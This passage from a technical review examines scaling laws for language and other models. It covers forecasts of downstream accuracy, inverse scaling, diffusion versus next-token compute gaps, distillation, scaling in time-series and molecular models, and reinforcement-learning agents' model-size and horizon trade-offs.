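Chance differences between runs are a further problem. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models that learned addition from different random starting points. The runs fell into two clusters even when measured by a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The average over many runs may therefore improve gradually without describing any single run well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported jumps.

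All-or-nothing scoring is still the right measure for someone who needs a whole program to work, even if the probability of each token improves smoothly.

### Forecasts that worked

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the accuracy of two much larger ones. The small models had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. One target had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 570 per parameter. The other had 13 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens, or roughly 380 per parameter. The ladder took less than 1% of the targets' combined compute. On four of eight tests, including MMLU, the predictions for both targets were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. Across all eight, the average error was about 4 points.

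Bhagia and colleagues needed the intermediate loss, because their average error was over 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from N and D. Total compute fitted the ladder models' task losses less well than N and D did, since a compute-optimal model and an over-trained one can use the same amount of compute.

Bhagia and colleagues also chose tests on which small models show progress, leaving out two that were too noisy. They scored each candidate answer separately and took the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. If the prompt instead lists the options and asks the model to pick a letter, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters. Even so, the forecasts for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, were off by about 17% of the true score. They report that Meta's Llama 3 team had earlier used the same kind of S-curve, but only for ARC-Challenge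 and with at least 5% of the target model's compute.

One reason for the remaining prediction errors is that the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure how the model splits probability among the wrong ones. A model that gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4 is right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5. Including the wrong answers in the loss did not solve this, and on MMLU it raised the prediction error from about 1% of the true score to almost 20%.

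Researchers can also use existing models instead of training a ladder of new ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), analysed 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. One combined score explained nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slope was about three times as steep for Llama 2 as for Pythia. Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-curves using such scores in place of compute. With these curves, they predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But the GPT-4 prediction requires the model's scores on simpler benchmarks, so it works only once the model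 has been trained. The method also does not show how to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

If all the small models score near zero, there is no accuracy trend to fit. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving the models hints, such as a worked solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, even for models that fail without them. They fit one S-curve to compute and hint strength together, then set the hints to zero to predict unaided accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of one trained with 10²³. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while an ordinary curve missed by 13 points. For this result, though, the hints came from a stronger model that was given the solutions. With other kinds of hints,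 which need only worked solutions, the method also improved forecasts for several other model families.

### How often is the trend regular?

The successful forecasts mostly concern tests on which accuracy changes predictably with loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

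A lower loss can also help on tasks outside the 39%. A sudden rise in accuracy counts as irregular even if an S-curve fits it, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for them.

Small changes in the setup could alter or reverse a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed better than those trained on C4 at the same loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but worse when it was measured on program code. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two groups looked equally good at the same loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 looked much better at the same loss on code.

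The relationship between loss and accuracy also depended on experimental details. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the experiments of Gadre and colleagues but improved steadily in another project, which offered more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre and colleagues found a trend across a wider range of losses, while the other project's models covered too narrow a range to show one.

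### Same training data, same curve

The reversals between C4 and RedPajama fit a broader pattern. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 saved copies of models. They plotted each model's loss on the correct answers of tests against its loss on general text, and fitted

test loss = E_test + K × (text loss − E_text)^κ

where the two E terms are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. Models trained on the same text fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size, optimizer or context length. Even Mamba, which has a very different architecture from a transformer, stayed close to the transformers' curve, and changing the tokenizer usually made little difference. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Merely removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly.

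The exchange rates are therefore more trustworthy when the training data stay the same. If a smaller model trained on more of the same text reaches the same loss as a larger one, its loss on test answers should be similar too. Lourie and colleagues rely on this relationship in "Small-Scale Experiments", their 2026 study of how to tune small models, even though they accept that a model's capabilities at a given loss are often hard to predict.

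But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. One set of Mamba models followed the curve closely on ARC-Challenge without ever doing better than guessing. Models with identical pre-training loss can also differ substantially on tasks, as they did in a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

Average loss can hide differences between models, because one may be better at common words and another at rare names. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small network to predict accuracy over the rest of a training run from the accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to the average loss, even though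 the S-curves were given the true future loss.

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that takes earlier accuracy as input, and only 10% from the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the accuracy record did not help. However, the S-curves were at a disadvantage. Each task had a single curve for models trained on 24 different datasets, and the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that each dataset needs its own. Hu and colleagues also forecast the rest of a run that has already started, so their method needs an accuracy record that a developer still choosing N and D does not have.

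### Knowledge favours parameters, code favours data

Even with the same training text, the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they found the model sizes with the lowest loss on the correct answers to factual questions and on code. Compared with the size that Llama 3's scaling law gives for overall loss, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens, especially at small budgets, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. The pattern also appeared on datasets they had set aside to check it.

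The training mix was 58% documents rich in facts and only 20% code, which could have caused the difference in best model size between factual questions and code. Roberts and colleagues tested this at the smallest budget by varying both shares. Adding text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But at equal shares of relevant text, factual questions still needed more parameters than code. The best sizes matched only when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

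The study suggests that facts are harder to compress than code. Many programs reuse the same patterns, but knowing one country's capital does not help a model predict another's, so it has to store each fact separately. If this is right, over-training a small model may weaken its factual recall more than its coding, though the study did not test this on heavily over-trained models.

The text used to measure loss matters for the same reason. Loss on ordinary web pages closely tracked loss on factual questions, and loss on a collection of code tracked loss on the coding tests. With the standard training mix, switching between the two texts changed the best model size by over 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. With some other mixes, the difference at the smallest budget was almost 50%.

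At fixed compute, making the model 10% larger would lower a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to about 17. Making it 30% larger would lower the ratio to about 12, and making it 50% larger would lower it to about 9.

These differences are compatible with the finding that models trained on the same text share one curve, provided the match is only approximate. If loss on every test depended only on loss on general text, all skills would have the same best ratio. But loss changes so little near the optimum that two skills can appear to follow the same curve on a plot and still have clearly different best model sizes. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, making a model 30% larger than is optimal at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP raises the loss by only 0.005 nats, or about 0.2%.

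Roberts and colleagues used loss, not accuracy, to find each optimum, and they tested different training mixes only at the smallest budget. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, but other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

### When a lower loss goes with worse results

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow or train for longer. Researchers call this inverse scaling. Suppose a prompt asks a model to write a familiar proverb but change the last word. A model that predicts ordinary text better will give the usual ending a higher probability, so it may be more likely to get the task wrong. Downward trends are unsafe to extrapolate, because on some tasks accuracy falls and then recovers.

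In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) measured a decline of this kind in models that read molecules written as strings of symbols. They trained models of 60,000 to 204 million parameters on 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens, then used them to predict 36 molecular properties, such as whether a compound inhibits HIV. Larger models, more data and longer training all lowered the pre-training loss, but they affected the predictions differently.

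| What the researchers increased | Pre-training loss | Property prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | fell | usually improved |
| Training data | fell | usually improved up to 2.7 billion tokens, then levelled off or worsened |
| Length of training | fell | peaked before the end of the first pass through the data |

The decline with longer training was clearest when Sagawa and Kojima kept the model fixed and trained only a linear predictor on its internal representations. In that test, lower pre-training loss tended to go with worse predictions on 26 of the 36 tasks. When they instead retrained the whole model for each task, which can change the relationship between loss and accuracy, the results mostly levelled off early.

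For predicting molecular properties, extra training tokens are a poor substitute for parameters. A small model trained for longer may match a larger one on pre-training loss but still make worse predictions. Repeated text cannot fully explain this, because performance peaked during the first pass through the training data. However, the experiments on data and training length used only one model size, 4.9 million parameters, and the models learned to fill in hidden symbols instead of predicting the next one, so the pattern may not hold for large language models.

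## What changes when the pre-training objective changes?

Nearly all the trade-offs between parameters and data so far come from models that predict the next token of a text. Researchers can also train a network to restore hidden words or imitate another model, or train it on images or molecules instead of text. The formula L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β often still fits, but with different constants, only some of which affect the trade-off.

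### Which constants matter

The floor, E, doesn't affect the best ratio of tokens to parameters, because it is the same for every N and D. If A and B rise by the same factor, the best ratio stays the same, but reaching a given loss takes more compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, raising both by 10% multiplies that compute by 1.7. Raising B alone increases both the compute needed and the best ratio.

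How the best ratio of data to model size changes with compute depends only on the relative size of the two exponents. Halving both exponents doesn't change that trend, but extra compute then reduces the loss much more slowly. A new objective can therefore greatly increase the compute needed to reduce the loss without changing how a developer should divide a larger compute budget between model size and data.

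### Learning to fill in gaps

The best-studied alternative for text is masked diffusion. For each training text, the training program picks a random masking rate r between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. With r = 0.4, "the ship left the harbour" might become "the ___ left the ___". The next time the model trains on that sentence, the gaps will probably be in different places.

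*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the two objectives side by side. For a text of T tokens, they amount to

next-token loss = −(1/T) × sum over all tokens of log p(token | earlier tokens)

masked loss = −(1/T) × average over random masks of [(1/r) × sum over hidden tokens of log p(token | visible tokens)]

The factor 1/r compensates for the smaller number of hidden tokens at low masking rates.

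A masked diffusion model writes text by starting with every position hidden and can fill in several at each step. This is potentially much faster than writing one token at a time, but the training task is harder. A next-token model learns to predict the last word of a five-word sentence from one context, the four words before it. A masked model has to predict it from any of 16 contexts, one for each way of hiding or showing the other four words. Uniform diffusion is harder still because it replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, so the model also has to work out which tokens are wrong.

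### Why the losses are not directly comparable

The masked loss equals the average loss when the model reveals the tokens of a text in random order. In practice, these models usually start with the positions where their predictions are most confident. The masked loss is also only an upper bound on the negative log-probability the model assigns to the text, and the gap between the two is unknown.

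A perfect model would have the same total loss whatever order it predicted the tokens in, because the conditional probabilities always multiply to the probability of the whole text. In theory, then, next-token and masked objectives have the same minimum loss if the text and tokenizer are the same. Real models have a higher loss than this minimum, and the upper bound used to estimate a masked model's loss can make the model look worse than it is.

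Different kinds of noise also lead to different bounds. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues therefore warn against ranking different types of diffusion model by loss (*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues found that their largest model, with 10 billion parameters, matched the scaling trend of DeepSeek's next-token models (*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). They take this as a sign that diffusion may be competitive at scale, but acknowledge that their losses are not directly comparable with those of next-token models.

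Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, scored the same masked models with both the bound and the exact loss when the model reveals the true tokens in its own preferred order. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted curves give 2.83 nats per token for the bound and 2.78 for the exact loss, compared with 2.38 for next-token models. Because the curves are so flat, this difference of 0.05 reduces the estimated compute gap from 17.8-fold with the bound to 12.8-fold with the exact loss.

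### How much more compute?

Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, found that an early kind of diffusion that adds continuous noise needed 64 times the compute of next-token training. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, reduced the factor to 16 by using masking. In both studies, loss fell with compute at about the same rate as for next-token models. At equal compute, the best diffusion models were a quarter the size of the best next-token models in the first study and about half the size in the second.

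These figures show roughly how the extra compute is split between parameters and tokens. If the best model size grows as the square root of compute, a next-token model with 16 times the compute would be four times larger. A masked model half that size would have twice the original parameters and need eight times as many tokens. With the steeper growth in the runs of Nie and colleagues, the factors are about three for parameters and five for tokens. The masked objective therefore seems to need more of both, but especially more data.

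Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP to see how much newer designs reduce the gap. Many recent diffusion models write text in blocks from left to right and apply diffusion only within each block. Another change splits the network into an encoder, which reads the finished text, and a decoder, which fills in the current block. The table shows how many times the compute of a next-token model each design needs to reach the same loss.

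| Design in Wang and colleagues | Gap using the bound | Gap using the exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Masking across the whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Part of this narrowing occurs because smaller blocks bring the objective closer to ordinary next-token prediction, which is equivalent to using blocks of one token. Smaller blocks also limit how many tokens the model can write at once, and writing many at once was the reason for using diffusion.

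Wang and colleagues tested the trend at a budget three times larger than any in the fit. All the losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted, but the gaps between designs were within 0.005 nats of their predicted values. However, the team used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, which can bend a scaling curve, as Porian and colleagues showed for next-token models.

They also counted training compute in more detail than 6ND does. A masked model relates each token to those on both sides, which takes about twice as much compute as relating it only to earlier tokens. In their smallest model, this work made up 29% of training compute, compared with 17% for a next-token model of the same size. Because 6ND omits this work, it underestimates compute more for masked models than for next-token models, particularly when the models are small.

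A compute gap measured by loss may not carry over to every task. Sahoo and colleagues estimated that, to reach the same loss, uniform diffusion needs about 23 times the compute of next-token training, and masked diffusion about 14 times. They then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens each. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the uniform model solved 65.8% of a test set, the next-token model 62.9% and the masked model 58.8%. But the next-token model did best on all six tests in which models choose the most probable answer, including ARC-Easy, where it scored 72.7% against the uniform model's 53.4%.

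### Does the best ratio change?

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (known as Quokka), Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that masked models need two to five times as much data as next-token models at the same compute. Doubling the tokens at fixed compute halves the model size, so the ratio of tokens to parameters becomes four times as high. The formulas from Quokka's equal-compute runs give 92 tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOP. LLaDA, a masked model, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, whereas the formulas give 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens for the same compute.

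Studies differ more on how the ratio changes with compute. The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a. Von Rütte and colleagues read the 2024 study's values off its plots. For their own models, they measured size by compute per token instead of parameters.

| Study | Objective | Exponent for model size | Best ratio after a thousandfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | next token | 0.49 | 1.15 times as high |
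| Nie and colleagues | next token | 0.64 | falls to about a seventh |
| Nie and colleagues | masked | 0.63 | falls to about a sixth |
| Von Rütte and colleagues | masked | 0.57 | falls to about 40% |
| Von Rütte and colleagues | uniform | 0.59 | falls to about 30% |
| Ni and colleagues (Quokka) | masked | 0.51 | falls to about 80% |

The exponent varies more between studies of masked models than between the two objectives in the 2024 study. This suggests that experimental methods, not the objectives, cause most of the disagreement. Von Rütte and colleagues criticise the 2024 study for using the same learning rate and batch size at every scale and for fitting a curve with no floor. They tuned both settings in 510 runs and found that their curves remained accurate in a run with 50 times the compute used for the fit.

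Comparing objectives using ratios from separate studies is even less reliable. Even when Videau and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same next-token runs, the best ratios from the two diverged widely as compute grew. The fourfold difference between masked and next-token models is more credible because several teams found it by training both kinds of model in the same setup.

### When text is scarce

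These comparisons used fresh text, so they penalised an objective that needs more tokens. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, repeated the text instead. They trained 100 masked and 100 next-token models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. Next-token models did better at first but then began to overfit. On 100 million unique tokens, they did best at 50 epochs, while masked models did best at 500 and reached a lower loss.

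Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for the value of repeated text has a constant, R*, which is larger when that value fades more slowly. When the formula was fitted to both kinds of model, R* was about 500 for masked models and 15 for next-token models. According to the formula, training for 100 epochs on the same text is worth one pass over 91 times as much fresh text for a masked model, but only 16 times as much for a next-token model.

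If the masked model needs eight times as many tokens, it must get the equivalent of 128 fresh passes from its data to match the 16 at which the next-token model levels off. That takes about 150 epochs, so the masked model should overtake at roughly that point. Overfitting in the next-token model would make the crossover come earlier. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a larger-scale example in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. Their masked model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook its next-token counterpart on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with a budget of about 150 passes. They also found that the crossover comes later with more or better text and earlier with larger models.

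The main objection is that the next-token models may have had too little protection against overfitting. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, while Kim and colleagues later found that their larger next-token models did best with about 30 times as much on repeated text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to the random hiding of input tokens rather than to the diffusion objective. It reports that next-token models can do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. However, Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to next-token models helped but did not close the gap. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) combines the next-token and diffusion objectives in one model.

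Masked models also overfit eventually. In the Quokka study, the loss starts to rise after a number of epochs that grows with the amount of unique text (U) as U^0.39 and shrinks with model size (N) as N^−0.55. The study estimates that a model with 10 billion parameters could train for about 1,100 epochs on 1 trillion tokens. That run would take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 66,000 times the largest budget in the study's equal-compute experiments, so the estimate is a long extrapolation.

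### Learning from a teacher, or changing objective late

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the actual next token alone, so the student can learn faster from the same text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) models the student's loss as a function of its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. A better teacher usually helps, but one that is too strong for the student can make the student worse.

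When a student model is distilled from a teacher, the usual count of training compute leaves out the operations needed to run the teacher. Training a student with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion operations per token, and running a teacher with 7 billion parameters over the same text adds another 14 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is worthwhile if a teacher already exists or will train several students. If a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training uses compute better. With enough data or compute, ordinary training catches up even when the teacher already exists or will be shared, so distillation affects how fast a small model learns more than how well it can eventually perform.

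Developers can also change the objective near the end of training. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), Tay and colleagues at Google briefly continued training PaLM, a next-token model with 540 billion parameters, on a mixture of tasks that included restoring missing stretches of text. The resulting model, U-PaLM, matched PaLM's average score on a set of tasks with about half the total compute. This saving was measured by task scores, so it cannot be compared with the compute gaps for diffusion, which were measured by loss.

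### Images, time series and molecules

Changing the data can also change the constants. In the 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues, higher image resolution nearly halved the exponent for model size. Yet the best model size grew with compute C at roughly C^0.7 for images, video, mathematics and text, so the exponents for size and data must have changed in roughly the same proportion. The value of 0.7 is doubtful, because the study predates the corrections that lowered the exponent for text from 0.73 to about 0.5.

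In *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters on 8 billion data points covering weather, traffic, energy use, share prices and sound. They scored the same kind of models in three ways and, for each score, fitted separate power laws for model size and data. These exponents imply that a model eight times larger needs about 4 times as much data to keep pace when scored by squared error, 5 times as much when scored by log-likelihood (the training objective), and 16 times as much when the score compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome.

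The exponent for log-likelihood also depends on an arbitrary constant added to the loss. A loss on continuous values can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1, but a power law cannot fit negative numbers. Edwards and colleagues therefore added 2 to every loss. A fall from −1.0 to −1.1 then counts as a 10% improvement. Adding 3 would have made it 5% and given a smaller exponent.

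Molecular models are the most extreme case. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* used ordinary next-token prediction on molecules written as strings of symbols in five notations. The exponent for data was 0.20 to 0.52, but the exponent for model size was only 0.017 to 0.059. Each tenfold increase in compute would therefore cut the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of five to nine. For SMILES, a common notation, the model would grow about ninefold and the data by only 9%.

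Such a lopsided rule is risky to extrapolate. With an exponent of 0.017, ten times the parameters reduce the size term by only 4%, which makes that term hard to distinguish from a constant floor. The researchers did 32 single-epoch runs for each notation, with at most 650 million parameters and 3 billion tokens. The size exponent also depends on the notation, and is more than three times as high in DeepSMILES as in SMILES for the same molecules. Because the notations can use different numbers of tokens for the same molecule, a lower loss per token doesn't necessarily mean better prediction of whole molecules.

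### Forecasting further ahead

In weather and other chaotic systems, small differences between two starting states grow quickly, so a distant forecast depends on more detail about the present. *A Horizon-Dependent Intrinsic-Dimension Theory of Scaling for Biological Forecasting* (2026) turns this into a scaling law for forecasts that look a time h ahead:

L = E(h) + A / N^(4/d) + B / D^(2/d)

Here d is the number of independent quantities that a model needs to track for the forecast. It grows with h:

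d = d₀ + (1 / log(1/ε)) × ∫₀ʰ Λ(τ) dτ

Λ is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby states move apart, and ε is a small tolerance. If d₀ is 2, Λ is 0.9 per unit of time, and ε is 0.01, forecasting 10 units ahead raises d from 2 to about 4, which halves both scaling exponents. Ten times the compute would then remove about 54% of the reducible loss, compared with about 78% for an immediate forecast.

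The exponent for model size is always twice the exponent for data. If compute is proportional to ND, the best model size therefore grows as C^(1/3) and the best amount of data as C^(2/3) at any forecast horizon. The best ratio of data to parameters can still change with the horizon, because it contains the factor (B / 2A)^(d/3). Longer forecasts need more data per parameter if B is more than twice A, and less if B is less than twice A.

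The paper tests the theory with 300 training runs on three simulated chaotic systems. When the network had to pass all its information through a single number, the measured exponent was 4.52, against a prediction of 4. This supports the link between dimension and exponent but doesn't directly test how the exponent changes with h. The paper also applies the theory to models of single cells and classifies several as too large to benefit from further scaling. This is more speculative, because the researchers could measure Lyapunov exponents directly only in the simulated systems.

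## Do the rules carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a network called the agent learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game. At each step, it observes the environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The aim is a high return, the total reward over an episode, such as one attempt at a level.

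The agent also produces its own data, so D is the number of steps it takes in the environment. Two language models of different sizes can train on the same text, but two agents will see different parts of a game because the better player reaches places the other never does. The data also change during training as the agent improves.

### Measuring progress without a loss

The earlier rules rely on a loss that falls smoothly with scale, but average return need not rise smoothly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates this with StarPilot, a shooting game that gives 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so its learning curve is uneven. Raising the end-of-level bonus from 10 points to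 50 would change the curve even if the agent played exactly as before.

Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least training compute that any model in the same family, whatever its size, needs to reach the same average return. If that minimum is 10¹⁶ FLOP for an average of 15 points, every agent that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶ FLOP, even one trained with ten times as much compute. Rescaling the points doesn't change intrinsic performance as long as better agents still score higher.

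The best agent at each budget has an intrinsic performance equal to its compute by definition, so that relationship is not a finding. The finding is that agents of all sizes, at different points in training, approximately follow

I^−c = (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

where I is intrinsic performance and N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. This has the same form as the additive formula for loss, without the floor. The definition of I forces c to equal αβ/(α+β). If compute is proportional to N times D, the best model size again grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

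A serious drawback of the measure is that it can't predict how well an agent trained on a larger compute budget will play, because nobody has yet measured the return that such a budget achieves. It can still show how to divide the budget between model size and data.

### Uncertain exponents, very different coefficients

Hilton and colleagues trained agents on three Procgen games, which have computer-generated levels, on a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on labelling handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The best model size grew as compute raised to a power, which was 0.40 to 0.65 for the Procgen games, 0.66 to 0.80 for MNIST and about 0.76 for Dota 2. With a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.40 means a model 16 times larger and 63 times as much data, while 0.76 means a model 190 times larger and only 5 times as much data.

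Hilton and colleagues warn against taking these exponents literally, since they "depend crucially on using well-tuned hyperparameters", meaning settings such as the learning rate. They took the results for several budgets from a single run, instead of training a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule for each budget. Other choices also changed the exponents. For the hard version of CoinRun, a Procgen game that an agent either wins or loses, the exponent was 0.43 when they measured intrinsic performance and 0.48 when they used the ratio of failures to successes. It was 0.63 when they made the networks deeper instead of wider.

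Hilton and colleagues also counted only the parameters in the part of the network they were scaling, which came to just 512 in the smallest Dota 2 model. Pearce and Song later showed that leaving out the embedding parameters can inflate the exponent for small language models, so the Dota 2 exponent may be too high for the same reason. Hilton and colleagues think careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every domain, but they consider their own results inconclusive.

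The coefficients differ by much more than tuning is likely to explain. At 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, their fit for Dota 2 gives a best model size of about 2 million parameters and 180 billion steps, roughly twice as many steps as in their longest run. For the same budget, the rule for language from Hoffmann and colleagues gives about 160 million parameters and 3 billion tokens. That is about 86,000 steps per parameter for Dota 2 and 20 tokens per parameter for language. Game steps and tokens are different units, but the comparison shows that applying the 20-token rule to game steps would be very misleading.

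Some of the variation comes from differences in the amount of arithmetic per parameter. A language model uses about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and the Dota 2 networks used 8 per step. The Procgen networks used about 2,100 in the experiments that varied width, because they applied the same parameters at many positions in an image and trained on each observation several times. When networks differ this much, Hilton and colleagues suggest measuring model size by the number of operations in one forward pass.

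Simulating the environment also takes compute. If one step takes as much compute as running a model with N_env parameters, the total is proportional to (N + N_env) × D. Training an agent with N much smaller than N_env is therefore usually inefficient, because the simulator uses most of the compute and shrinking the model saves little.

As with language models, parameters can replace data only up to a point. For the hard version of StarPilot, the fitted formula implies that even an infinitely wide network would need about half as many steps as the experiment's largest model to reach that model's final performance.

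### What a longer horizon costs

An action may pay off much later, so a learning algorithm has to decide how far ahead to look when it assigns credit for a reward. It usually does this with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, counting a reward that comes k steps later at γ^k of its value. Hilton and colleagues define the horizon length h by

γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

With h = 1, γ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. With h = 256, γ is 0.992, and a reward 100 steps later counts almost half as much as an immediate one.

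One experiment varied the horizon, h, in the MNIST task, where the agent sees a random digit at each step and receives 1 point for labelling it correctly. The agent's answer doesn't affect the next digit, so later rewards are irrelevant to judging that answer. With a longer horizon, the algorithm evaluates each answer using the rewards from more of these unrelated steps. This adds noise whose variance is proportional to h + 1/h − 2, which is zero at h = 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large.

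Averaging over more steps compensates for the noise, and twice the variance takes twice the steps. Because the task has some variance of its own even when h = 1, the data needed for a given performance have a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon:

steps needed ≈ a + b × h

Suppose a is 10 million steps and b is 0.1 million. A horizon of 1 then takes 10.1 million steps, and a horizon of 100 takes 20 million, about twice as many. Raising the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 increases the total from 110 million to 210 million, so at long horizons the data needed grow almost in proportion to the horizon.

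Hilton and colleagues measured how many steps agents needed to reach 99% accuracy at horizons from 1 to 256. The results lay close to straight lines, though less so for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell as the horizon increased. They suspect poor settings caused this.

A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the rule for the best model size. According to the fitted equations, the budget at which 1 million parameters is the best size is about 5 times larger at a horizon of 256 than at a horizon of 1. If data requirements were proportional to the horizon, the budget would be 256 times larger. The exponent also fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Hilton and colleagues think 0.66 is probably an underestimate, because the larger models had not trained long enough at long horizons to reach their most efficient point.

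The toy task leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The agent gets feedback at every step, its actions don't affect what it sees next, and it never has to explore. If a reward came only after 20 correct choices in a row between two options, random play would earn it about once in a million attempts. Each additional choice would halve that chance, so the data needed could grow much faster than linearly with task length. Some forecasters include this kind of sparse reward in an "effective horizon length", a multiplier on the data needed. The experiment isolates only the difficulty of assigning credit over a longer period. It is also unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

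### Elo ratings and board games

In two-player games, researchers can measure performance by who beats whom. The Elo system, developed for chess, gives each player a rating R such that player 1's expected score against player 2 is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, the odds follow a power law in compute if the rating rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute.

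Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searching ahead from each position. Between random and perfect play, the Elo rating of the best agent at each compute level rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time.

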